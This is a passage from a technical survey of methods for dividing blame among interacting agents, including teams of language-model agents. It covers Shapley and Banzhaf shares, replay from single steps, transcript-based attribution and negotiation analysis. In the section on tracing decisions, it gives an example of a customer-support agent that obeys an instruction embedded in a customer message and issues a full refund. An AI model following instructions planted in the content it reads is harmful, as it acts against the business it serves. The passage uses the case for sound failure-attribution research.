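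Lloyd Shapley devised the value with economic games in mind. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The coalition is the group of players who come before that player in a random order. In one example, one player owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. Whoever arrives second completes the pair, so each player's value is 50 cents. The same reasoning applies to two stubborn hare hunters. Whichever is replaced second accounts for all 6 units, so each has a share of 3. If another player with a right glove joins the glove game, the left glove's owner has a value of 67 cents and the right gloves' owners have 17 cents each, because either right glove can complete the pair.

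### Teams of language models

With n agents, the evaluator averages over all n! orders of replacement, which requires measuring the loss for every group of replaced agents. With two agents, there are only four groups (counting the one with no replacements), and the previous section covered them all. The number of groups doubles with each additional agent, and rerunning long conversations takes a lot of compute.

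Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a Shapley-value procedure for teams of language models, such as a planner, a database agent and an analyst who together answer a question about data. To simulate an agent's absence, the evaluator replays the original record up to that agent's first turn. From there, a fixed baseline policy replaces the agent, and the remaining agents generate new messages with the same random seeds. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also uses Shapley values to allocate responsibility when such teams fail.

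With a fixed baseline, a share can be negative. Yang and colleagues divide a team's success, so a negative share there means that the team does better without the agent. A negative share of a shortfall means that the agent reduces the shortfall relative to the baseline. Suppose agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 defects, and the reference for each place is an even mix of cooperators and defectors. Then Δ1 = −1.5, Δ2 = 0.5 and Δ = −0.5, which gives agent 1 a share of −1.25 and agent 2 a share of 0.75. Agent 1's share is negative because a cooperator does better than the mix. If the reference is the best available replacement, no share can be negative.

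*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that all such methods estimate what a modified system would do, when the evaluator wants to know what each agent contributed to the actual run. It looks for contributions in the workflow itself, where agents pass on, reuse and transform one another's messages. The objection is somewhat persuasive for credit but less so for shortfalls, because a shortfall is already a comparison with an outcome that did not happen.

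### From one shared payoff to two

The most thorough comparison of division rules is the one by Triantafyllou and colleagues, whose agents all share a single reward. J(π) is the expected discounted return of a joint policy π, meaning the sum of expected rewards with later rewards counting for less. If πᵇ is the agents' actual behaviour and π* is the best joint policy, the quantity to divide is

Δ = J(π*) − J(πᵇ).

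For any group S of agents, Δ_S is the best return available if only the members of S change their policies, minus the actual return. A method of blame attribution is any rule that takes the game and the policies and returns a score of zero or more for each agent. Adding a member to a group can't lower Δ_S, because the new member could keep its current policy. So Δ is at least as large as either Δ1 or Δ2.

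The mathematics still works if an evaluator replaces the shared reward with the sum of two different payoffs. As with the welfare-maximising response, the evaluator then has to assume that total welfare is a fair standard for each agent, and the two payoffs must be on a common scale. Shapley says of his own value that using a single number for a coalition's worth implies that the players measure utility on the same scale and can transfer it freely. Where they can't, he says, one has to introduce hypothetical exchange rates between their utilities.

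The scale of the payoffs can change the shares a great deal. When both agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each has a share of 2. Suppose agent 1's payoffs are doubled. Replacing agent 1 with a cooperator then raises welfare from 3 to 5, so Δ1 = 2. Replacing agent 2 with a cooperator raises it from 3 to 10, so Δ2 = 7, and Δ is also 7. The Shapley shares become 1 and 6. The agents behave identically, but agent 2 now bears most of the loss, essentially for refusing to let agent 1 exploit it.

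*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to language models with separate rewards, and meets the transfer assumption by letting the agents transfer reward to each other. In its Escape Room game, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever that lets the other leave through a door and gain 10. Neither agent can earn the joint reward of 9 alone, and their positions are otherwise symmetrical, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent that escapes transfers 5.5 to the other, which leaves each with 4.5.

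Hua and colleagues give a formula for use after a task. It uses an agent's marginal contribution to the full team as its contribution to every coalition, so averaging over coalitions just returns that same number. If an agent alone earns nothing in the Escape Room, the formula would give each agent 9, though there is only 9 to share. This is the same overlap that made R's and T's separate savings add up to 18.

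### Five rules applied to the small games

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five ways to turn the removable shortfalls into scores.

- *Marginal contribution* gives each agent its own removable shortfall, so βᵢ = Δᵢ.
- *The Shapley value* averages what replacing an agent saves over all orders of replacement.
- *The Banzhaf index* averages the same savings over all groups of other agents that might already have gone, with equal weight for every group. With two agents there are only two such groups, nobody and the other agent, so it equals the Shapley value.
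- *Max-efficient rationality* distributes as much blame as possible without giving any group more than Δ_S. With two agents, this means maximising β1 + β2 subject to β1 ≤ Δ1, β2 ≤ Δ2 and β1 + β2 ≤ Δ.
- *Average participation* takes each group in turn, splits its Δ_S equally among the members that have any influence, and averages the results over all groups. An agent has influence if adding it to at least one group increases what replacement can save.

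If both agents in a pair have influence, average participation simplifies to

β1 = (Δ1 + ½Δ)/3,

because there are three groups to average over: agent 1 alone, agent 2 alone, and both.

The table uses welfare-maximising replacements and, for Δ, the best joint choice.

| Agents 1 and 2 | Δ1, Δ2, Δ | Marginal contribution | Shapley and Banzhaf | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
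| Hare, Hare | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag, Hare | 2, 8, 8 | 2, 8 | 1, 7 | total 8, not unique | 2, 4 |
| Defect, Defect | 3, 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | total 4, not unique | 1.67, 1.67 |
| Cooperate, Defect | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.67 |
| Different rules | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | total 5, not unique | 2.5, 2.5 |

The rules differ most for the two hare hunters. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign each of them 0, because neither could have helped by changing alone. The Shapley value divides the whole shortfall of 6 between them, and average participation divides only 2 of it. All three results come from the same four welfare figures, so more data about the hunters would not settle which rule to use. The evaluator has to decide whether an agent can be responsible for part of a loss that it could not have reduced alone, and some would leave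 such a loss undivided.

In the clash of conventions, marginal contribution instead assigns too much blame. Either agent could have recovered all 5 units alone, so it assigns 10 units of blame for a loss of 5. Max-efficient rationality keeps the total at 5 but allows any division of it, from 0 and 5 to 5 and 0. For the stag hunter with a hare-hunting partner, it allows any amount of blame from 0 to 2. An evaluator who uses this rule therefore also needs a tie-breaker, which in the clash would determine the entire division.

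### What the rules guarantee

A list of properties helps in choosing between the rules, because most people can judge a general principle more easily than a score of 1.67. Triantafyllou and colleagues use their own terms for some of the properties, given here in brackets.

- Full division (efficiency): the scores add up to Δ.
- No over-blaming (validity): the scores never add up to more than Δ.
- No over-blamed group (rationality): no group has a higher total score than its own Δ_S.
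- Symmetry: two agents whose replacements always save equal amounts have equal scores.
- No blame without influence (invariance): an agent scores 0 if replacing it never saves anything, whichever others have gone.
- Contribution monotonicity: a score depends only on what replacing the agent saves at each stage, and it doesn't fall when all of those savings stay the same or rise.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent switches to a policy that does at least as well with the same partners, its score doesn't rise.

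| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full division | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |
| No over-blaming | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No over-blamed group | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No blame without influence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
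| Performance monotonicity | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

The entries hold for any number of agents. For a pair, the Banzhaf index has all the properties of the Shapley value. The weaker form of full division requires the scores to add up to the average of Δ_S over all groups, which is (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 for the hare hunters.

The cooperator with a defecting partner has no influence on the shortfall. Replacing it doesn't reduce the shortfall, whether or not the defector is also replaced, so every rule assigns it 0. The stag hunter with a hare-hunting partner does have influence, because it could have reduced the shortfall by 2 by hunting hare, so the Shapley value still assigns it 1 of the 8 units.

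The case for the Shapley value rests largely on a theorem that the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985, which shows that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies full division, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this remains true in their setting. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) restates the theorem for the finer-grained task of dividing the effect of a single action among the agents whose later behaviour passed it on. An evaluator who accepts all three principles must therefore use the Shapley value. But an evaluator may well reject full division, and the example of the hare hunters is a good reason to hesitate over it.

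Without full division, the remaining properties are too easy to satisfy. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a rule assigning everyone 0 has all of them, though it would explain none of the shortfall. They also warn that too much blame is unfair and too little can encourage bad conduct.

None of the properties takes duties into account. In an example from the same paper, two drivers collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing else to prevent the accident. The other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided the collision by speeding. Attribution rules based only on outcomes assign more blame to the law-abiding driver. Triantafyllou and colleagues see their scores as complementing judgments about broken rules. An evaluator of negotiating agents would similarly have to record a broken contract or a forged system message separately, because neither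 necessarily affects the removable shortfall.

### Doing better and getting more blame

Performance monotonicity matters when the scores have consequences. If an agent's owner pays for each unit of blame, the owner should not pay more when the agent improves its pair's result. The Shapley value can break this rule in a single round of the Stag Hunt.

Suppose agent 2 always hunts hare. If agent 1 hunts stag, the pair's welfare is 2 and agent 1's Shapley share of the shortfall is 1. If agent 1 switches to hare, welfare rises to 4 and agent 1's share rises to 3. The switch reduces the shortfall but triples the blame assigned to agent 1.

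The reason becomes clear when the second half of the formula is written out. Δ − Δ2 is what replacing agent 1 still saves after agent 2 has given way to the best partner for agent 1. It equals the best possible welfare minus the highest welfare that anyone could reach together with agent 1. The actual partner has dropped out of it altogether. So an agent's Shapley share is the average of two amounts:

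- what a better choice would have saved with the actual partner, and
- how far the agent's policy holds down even the best partner.

| Agent 1's choice, with a partner that hunts hare | Saved by a better choice with this partner | Held back from the best partner | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hare | 0 | 6 | 3 |

A stag hunter can reach 10 with the right partner, while a hare hunter can never reach more than 4. Switching to hare was the right response to this partner, but it lowers the most the pair could achieve with any other partner. The Shapley value includes both effects, and here the second is larger.

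Whether this is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants from the score. If the partner may change soon, it can be reasonable to favour the agent that would be ready to work with a better one. If the partner is fixed, the score rewards the agent for behaviour that earns it nothing, so it would be a bad training signal for an agent that should adapt to the partners it has.

Marginal contribution and average participation do better in this case. The switch lowers agent 1's blame from 2 to 0 under the first rule and from 2 to 1 under the second. But Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy full division, symmetry, no blame without influence and performance monotonicity together, so any rule that fixes this problem must give up another property.

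The proof uses only one small game. Two agents with a shared reward each choose 0, 1 or 2. The reward is 0 if both choose 0. It is 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 0 and the other chooses 2. Every other combination yields 0.9.

1. Both agents choose 0 and receive nothing. Either could have raised the reward to 2 alone, so their positions are identical. Symmetry and full division give each a score of 1.
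2. Agent 1 switches to 1, and the reward rises to 0.9. By performance monotonicity, its score may not exceed 1.
3. Agent 2 now has no influence. With agent 1 choosing 1, every choice of agent 2 yields 0.9, and once agent 1 changes to 2, agent 2's present choice already yields the maximum. Its score must be 0.
4. The remaining shortfall is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and full division assigns all of it to agent 1, whose score has risen from 1 to 1.1.

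After the improvement, only agent 1 could still reduce the loss. It had shared a loss of 2 with its partner, and it now bears a loss of 1.1 alone. Since the proof doesn't use the Shapley formula, the same failure occurs under any other rule that divides the full loss, treats agents symmetrically, and assigns no blame to an agent without influence.

Triantafyllou and colleagues designed average participation as a compromise. It keeps symmetry and the rule of no blame without influence, and it never over-blames, but it gives up full division. In return, an agent's score can't rise when performance improves, as long as the same agents have influence before and after the change. Without that condition, the score can rise. In the game used in the proof, agent 2 loses its influence when agent 1 switches. Agent 1's average participation still falls from 1 to 0.73, but it would have risen to 1.13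 if the middling reward had been 0.3 instead of 0.9.

The Shapley value shows the same weakness in an experiment with a longer task, set on a grid of 64 cells. Two agents steer one actor towards a goal worth 1, past cells that carry penalties of up to 0.5. One agent chooses the moves and sometimes misjudges the penalized cells. The other can replace a move with the best one, at a penalty of 0.05. Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the overriding agent on a model of its partner and varied the model's accuracy. The team's return is highest when the model is correct, so a rule that encourages good performance should assign the overriding agent the least blame then.

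Marginal contribution and average participation did so, and the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. Max-efficient rationality matched marginal contribution only when ties were broken to give the overriding agent as much blame as possible. The Stag Hunt suggests an explanation for the result. An override carries a penalty of 0.05 even when the partner would have moved well, so a policy that overrides as often as this partner requires also holds back a partner that needs no correction.

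When interests differ, performance monotonicity alone does not give an agent a reason to cooperate, because a change that helps the pair may lower the agent's payoff by more than it lowers the penalty for blame. Suppose both agents defect and each owner is penalized for every unit of their agent's blame score. An agent that switches to cooperation loses 1 point of payoff, and its score falls to 0. The switch is worthwhile if the penalty per unit exceeds 0.33 points under marginal contribution, 0.5 under the Shapley value or 0.6 under average participation. An agent that stops exploiting a cooperator loses 2 points and lowers its Shapley score by only 1 unit, so the penalty per unit must exceed 2 points.

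A penalty between those figures reduces the pair's loss but leaves one agent exploiting the other, which the designer may not want. At 1 point per unit of Shapley share, mutual defection yields −1 for each agent, and one-sided defection yields 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Each agent then does best to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. The stable outcomes are therefore the two in which only one agent defects, and the pair loses 1 unit instead of 4. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) studies this kind of trade-off formally. It allocates responsibility by the Shapley value in games where every agent has its own reward, and computes Nash equilibria (combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone) in which agents weigh responsibility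 against expected reward.

### When several agents have to change together

A second experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues varies how many agents have to change before anything improves. Four agents move through a graph with an upper and a lower level, and their policies always choose the upper level. At nearly every step, the team gains 1 point if the agents on the lower level have enough total weight, and loses 1 point otherwise. The agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the required total is 1, 7, 9 or 10, depending on the version, so at least one, two, three or four agents must move, respectively.

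Because a group of replacements either meets the requirement or achieves nothing, the total blame under each rule can be calculated from the weights and thresholds. The table gives it as a percentage of the shortfall.

| Agents that must move, at least | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
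| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

The agents' marginal contributions add up to four times the loss when any one agent can fix the problem alone, and to zero when the repair takes more than one. An evaluator who replaced one agent at a time would therefore find four faulty agents in the easiest version and none in the other three, although the policies are the same in all four. When the repair takes four agents, average participation still distributes some of the loss, but only a fifteenth of it, so the team could easily be mistaken for nearly efficient.

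The Banzhaf shares add up to more than 100% when at least two agents must move. In that version, the agents with weights 3 and 4 can meet the threshold of 7 together, and so can the agents with weights 1, 2 and 4. The agent with weight 4 is decisive for five of the eight groups that the others can form, so its share of the loss is 63%. The agent with weight 3 has 38% and the two lightest have 13% each, for a total of 125% before rounding. The corresponding Shapley shares are 58%, 25%, 8% and 8%.

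The same difficulty appears in its simplest form with a pair, as in the row for the two hare hunters. It matters more when an evaluator extends the method from two negotiators to a whole supply chain. The evaluator should then report what fraction of Δ the chosen rule has distributed, or readers may mistake a low distributed total for a small loss.

### The same pairs with another measure

All the shares so far divide lost welfare. The formulas also work with the largest equal gain, where each Δ is the amount by which a replacement lowers that gain. The resulting shares for a given pair can be quite different.

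| Agents 1 and 2 | Δ1, Δ2, Δ in lost welfare | Shapley shares | Δ1, Δ2, Δ in equal gain | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, Defect | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Stag, Hare | 2, 8, 8 | 1, 7 | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Hare, Hare | 0, 0, 6 | 3, 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Under mutual defection, the agents share the blame equally on both measures, but the effects of replacing them combine differently. Measured by lost welfare, replacing one defector with a cooperator recovers 3 of the 4 units, and replacing the other recovers the last unit. Measured by equal gain, a single replacement removes the entire shortfall. The overlap Δ1 + Δ2 − Δ is 2 on both measures, which is half the shortfall in lost welfare and all of it in equal gain. On the equal-gain measure, mutual defection looks like a clash of conventions, which either side can resolve by giving way.

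For the mismatched hunters, the overlap itself changes from 2 to 0. The stag hunter could have raised total welfare by hunting hare, but the largest equal gain would have stayed at 3, so it no longer bears any blame and the hare hunter bears all of it. The stag hunter's incentives are still wrong, because switching to hare would leave the largest equal gain at 3 but raise its share from 0 to 1.5, which again violates performance monotonicity.

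If side payments are unlimited, the largest equal gain is half of the lost welfare. Switching from lost welfare to the largest equal gain therefore halves Δ1, Δ2 and Δ, so every rule divides the loss in the same proportions under both measures.

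## Tracing the shortfall to decisions within one interaction

The Shapley value and its alternatives divide a loss between whole policies, and they require runs in which other policies replace the agents' own. Someone repairing an agent often has only one transcript and wants to know which decision in it caused the harm. That decision may come before the step where the harm becomes visible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The money is paid out at the third step, but only because the agent decided to refund at the second.

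### Replaying from one step

Shah's procedure tests a step by having the agent decide it again:

1. Keep every recorded action before step k.
2. Discard the action at step k and draw a new one from the same policy in the same situation.
3. Let the interaction run to its end, with every later step decided afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the outcomes with the recorded one.

A language model's choices vary from run to run, so the result for each step is a distribution of outcomes. Shah reports a confidence interval with every estimate. For example, if 2 of 20 replays end badly, the estimated chance of a bad outcome is 10%. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 3% to 30%.

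Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one run out of ten, agent 1 misreads a message in round 3, and it never misreads one in any other round. When this happens, agent 1 defects, agent 2 retaliates in round 4, agent 1 retaliates for that in round 5, and they take turns defecting until the end. The pair loses 1 unit in each of rounds 3 through 10, for a total of 8.

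Replaying from agent 1's move in round 3 gives an average loss of 0.8, an improvement of 7.2. Replaying from round 1 gives the same improvement, although nothing went wrong there, because that replay also includes a new decision in round 3. From round 4 on, the improvement is 0. We therefore can't locate the mistake from the size of the improvement. Shah picks the latest step whose interval excludes zero, here round 3, and calls it the point of commitment. In an artificial three-step model where the middle step was decisive, this rule gave the correct step.

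The rule works less well when a loss builds up gradually. Suppose agent 2 forgives a defection three times in ten, but did not do so in this transcript. Replaying its move in round 10 then saves 0.3 units on average, and with enough runs the interval excludes zero. The rule would pick agent 2's last retaliation rather than the slip that led to it. Measuring how much each recorded action raises the expected loss is more informative, because these increases can be added together. The slip raises the expected loss by 3.9, and agent 2's four failures to forgive raise it by 3.7 in total. The remaining 0.4 is the loss the pair could expect before the game began.

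Replays of this kind compare an agent's decision with others the same agent might have made, so they find decisions that turned out unusually badly for that agent but not policies that are bad throughout. For example, two agents that always defect lose 40 units in ten rounds, yet every step has an effect of zero because resampling it always produces another defection. Shah's software also lets the evaluator force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history, or swap the model from a given step onward. Swapping the model this way amounts to substituting the agent partway through the interaction. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the evaluator replaces a step, reruns what follows, and looks for the smallest edit that turns failure into success.

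For agents with different interests, the evaluator also has to choose an outcome score. Averaging lost welfare over replays is safe, but averaging the largest equal gain can hide a shortfall. If half the replays of a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma end at 0,5 and half at 5,0, the largest equal gain is 0 in every replay, so its average is 0 too, even though the agents' payoffs average 2.5 each and both could have had 3.

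### When a failure needs two wrong steps

Suppose a deal fails only if the seller's message and the buyer's reply both go wrong, and each goes wrong in a tenth of runs. Both went wrong in the transcript. If the evaluator keeps one mistake and resamples the other step, the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.1. Each step therefore has an effect of 0.9, and the two effects add up to 1.8.

The evaluator could instead resample the other step in every run. Holding one mistake fixed then raises the chance of failure only from 0.01 to 0.1, so each step has an effect of 0.09 and the two effects sum to 0.18. The amount to explain is 0.99, the difference between certain failure and the 0.01 chance that both steps go wrong in a fresh run. As mistakes become rarer, the earlier sum approaches 2 and this one approaches 0.

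Shah resolves this with the Shapley value, treating steps as the players and fixing them at their recorded actions in random order. In the example, each step has a share of (0.9 + 0.09)/2 = 0.495, and the shares add up to 0.99. Shah himself tested this on an artificial model with three steps, two of which had to fail together. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. The single-step effects added up to more than the total.

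Both of Shah's tests used artificial models of a single agent's run. With two agents, the evaluator would have to add up the shares of each agent's steps, and the totals depend on how the transcript is divided into steps. If a failure requires one rare mistake by the seller and two by the buyer, each of those three steps gets a share of about a third, so the buyer's total is about two thirds. Treating each agent as one player gives them half each. Step shares are therefore better for finding what to repair within an agent than for dividing a loss between agents.

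### Checking the replay

A replay is informative only if it restores the original situation. Hosted language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because their arithmetic depends on how the provider groups requests. Shah recommends reporting how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Shah's paper doesn't report this figure, and they found no measured check of this kind in the other replay methods they examined.

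They ran their own check on 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random. A fixed script, with no language model, continued each task. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The final grades never differed, so checking only the grades would have missed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed every difference. An evaluator should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original run, because replays can agree with one another without matching it.

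Evaluators can also change what an agent remembers. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied social dilemmas, where the agents' interests conflict, and found that a longer accessible history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. They then replaced the visible history with invented cooperative records of the same length. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, this raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models improved less. Cooperation therefore depended on the content of the memory as well as its length.

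Editing an agent's memory doesn't undo what happened in the world. If two negotiators argued until the deadline was close, deleting the argument from their memories won't restore the time they lost. To measure the argument's full effect, the evaluator has to restart the interaction from before it began.

### How an action works through the other agent

Of the 8 units that the tit-for-tat players lost, 1 was lost in round 3 itself and 7 came from how both agents responded later. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) develops a measure of the effect an action has through agents' later responses. Its main example is an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, which a clinician can override. A different recommendation might have saved the patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in, so the patient's survival would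 be little evidence that the recommended treatment was better.

Measuring the effect that passes through the clinician requires comparing three scenarios. In the first, the AI makes the alternative recommendation, and the evaluator notes how the clinician would respond from then on. The second is what actually happened. The third keeps all of the AI's recorded actions but has the clinician respond as in the first. The clinician-specific effect is the outcome of the third scenario minus the outcome of the second.

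The same method shows what would have changed if agent 1 had cooperated in round 3:

| Source of the change | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move in round 3 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Agent 2's later moves | +12 | −8 | +4 |
| Agent 1's later moves | −6 | +9 | +3 |
| Total | +4 | +4 | +8 |

Agent 2's retaliation accounts for half of the lost welfare, but agent 2 would have lost 8 points by giving it up while agent 1 kept defecting. An evaluator who looked only at welfare would miss agent 2's loss. In the sepsis experiments, the clinician and the AI share a single goal, so this conflict between total welfare and an agent's own payoff doesn't arise.

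Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated failed treatments and found 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. A parameter from 0 to 1 set how much the clinician trusted the AI. Even at 0.6, close to 40% of the alternative AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. As expected, the effect was zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely and never overrode it.

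The effects through separate agents may not add up to their joint effect. They do in the table, where 4 and 3 make 7, but *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* reports discrepancies of up to 95% in a similar sepsis experiment with 8,728 alternative actions. The paper therefore uses the Shapley value to divide the joint effect between the agents, and separates the joint effect from the effect that passes through the patient's condition. In one case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. The two agents' later responses accounted for 45.6% of the override's effect and the patient's condition for 54.4%.

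The paper suggests that such figures could be used to assign blame. A clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI could hardly have predicted its responses, so the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding it. By the same reasoning, agent 1 could avoid blame for the 4 units lost through agent 2's retaliation only if it had no reason to expect tit-for-tat.

To estimate these effects, the evaluator has to know how the same clinician, with the same unobserved influences, would have acted in a different situation. This requires an assumption that experiments can't fully test. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a higher draw of the hidden noise never leads to a lower value. When they tested a six-agent game whose true model they knew, choosing the wrong order could make the estimates considerably worse.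 For language models, the corresponding step would be to give both versions of a conversation the same random draws. Shah considers this hard once the conversations have diverged and leaves it for later work.

### Two cars in the snow

Chance can also limit the extent to which anyone could have prevented an outcome. Mu and Najib describe two autonomous cars approaching a snowy junction. If neither stops, they crash. When braking, the first car fails to stop 20% of the time, and the second fails 60% of the time. Both choose not to brake, and they collide.

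For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep that group's strategies fixed and let the others do whatever makes a crash least likely.

| Cars that keep to not braking | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's Shapley share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 because a 0.12 chance of a crash would have remained even if both had braked. The first car bears more responsibility for the same choice because its brakes were more likely to work.

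This calculation uses the cars' strategies and known probabilities, so the evaluator needs a model of the game as well as the transcript. Strategies may depend only on the current state, so for tit-for-tat the state would have to include the partner's last move. The cars' interests differ because each wants to save its own time, but Mu and Najib assume that both would rather avoid the crash. That assumption fails for an agent that exploits a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An evaluator could still ask what would have happened if the defector had tried to prevent the loss, but this sets a standard for the defector and doesn't predict what it would do.

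### Reading the transcript without reruns

The easiest method is to give the transcript to a language model and ask which step caused the failure, but the results have been poor. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of language models, and *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models are generally below 10%. A smaller model trained on replayed and deliberately damaged runs beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%. Newer models may do better. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, instead tried to identify the decisive step from a language model's internal activations, but before further training, the activations only weakly distinguished it from other steps.

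Attribution is difficult partly because the correct answer is often uncertain. *Who&When Pro* deals with this by replaying successful runs up to some step and then inserting an error, which produced 12,326 failures with known origins. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to judging from transcripts at all, arguing that a reader can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. They cite a study in which one supposed type of failure, inadequate verification, was also frequent in successful runs.

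The decisive step is usually defined as the earliest one whose correction alone would reverse the outcome. This definition also assumes that such a step exists, but when two hunters both stubbornly hunt hare, no single correction would reverse the outcome. Yang and colleagues point out that marking everything after the first error as wrong penalizes agents that try to repair an earlier mistake.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a more structured way to read a transcript. A language model starts from the parts of the final answer that earned points and traces each back through the messages that supported it. If agent B supplied the evidence and agent E used it in the answer, they share the credit equally. An agent that only rephrased the evidence gets no credit if E didn't need the new version.

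The paper tested this method, called SLIC, on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the system then combined their answers. The reference was the exact Shapley value, and a method's rank agreement is 1 when it puts the agents in the same order as the reference. Leave-one-out removes one agent at a time and records how far the score falls.

| Method | Error in the agents' scores | Rank agreement | Model calls per question |
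|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 15.08 | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| Language model judging the whole transcript | 12.90 | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| SLIC | 6.61 | 0.814 | 13.7 |

SLIC halves the judge's error at the same cost. Leave-one-out makes two agents seem useless when they supply the same information, because removing either one changes nothing. But this was an easy test for SLIC, since the agents didn't interact and the researchers excluded scoring criteria on which their judge was inconsistent. Some of SLIC's larger errors involved points deducted for mistakes, which it sometimes counted with the wrong sign, and requirements that several agents had failed together. Shortfalls often consist of such joint failures. The agents also shared one score, so an evaluator would need to account for each side's payoff separately before using SLIC on a negotiation.

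### Offers that leave both sides worse off

An evaluator who knows both sides' preferences in a negotiation can check offers without a judge or a replay. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov (2007), in *Analysis of negotiation dynamics*, observed that people usually judge a negotiation by the efficiency of its outcome and pay less attention to how the parties reached it. They classify each offer by how it changes both sides' utility. A concession lowers the utility of the side that makes it and raises the other's, while a demand for more does the opposite. Steps that lower both sides' utility matter most for a shortfall.

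In the earlier phone example, the buyer values the phone at 100 and the seller can supply it for 60. A warranty is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. The seller first offers the phone with the warranty for 85, which would give the buyer 30 and the seller 20. It then offers the phone without the warranty for 78. This second offer is worse for both, giving the buyer 22 and the seller 18, although the lower price makes it look like a concession. If the buyer accepts, the pair loses 10 units, and the transcript shows that the second offer took them off the frontier.

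This classification was made for parties with separate utilities, so it needs no adjustment when interests differ. It doesn't show whether the seller was careless, because the seller may not have known how much the buyer valued the warranty. It also doesn't show whether the step mattered, because the buyer might have insisted on the warranty anyway. Only replays from that offer would show how often the buyer would have insisted.

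The method also misses losses that occur because nobody proposed a better option. If the seller never mentions the warranty and the two sides only haggle over price, every offer helps one side exactly as much as it hurts the other. No step lowers both utilities, yet the deal falls 10 units short.

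## Shortfalls that come from the combination of agents

If neither side mentions the warranty, either could recover the 10 units by bringing it up, as long as the other agrees. Two stubborn hare hunters' loss also comes from how the agents combine, but neither can recover anything unless both change.

### The interaction term

Δ1, Δ2 and Δ are the reductions in loss from replacing agent 1, agent 2 and both. The interaction term is the joint reduction minus the two separate ones:

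I = Δ − Δ1 − Δ2.

If the same reference policies appear in the single and the joint replacements, this equals

I = L(ρ₁, π₂) + L(π₁, ρ₂) − L(π₁, π₂) − L(ρ₁, ρ₂).

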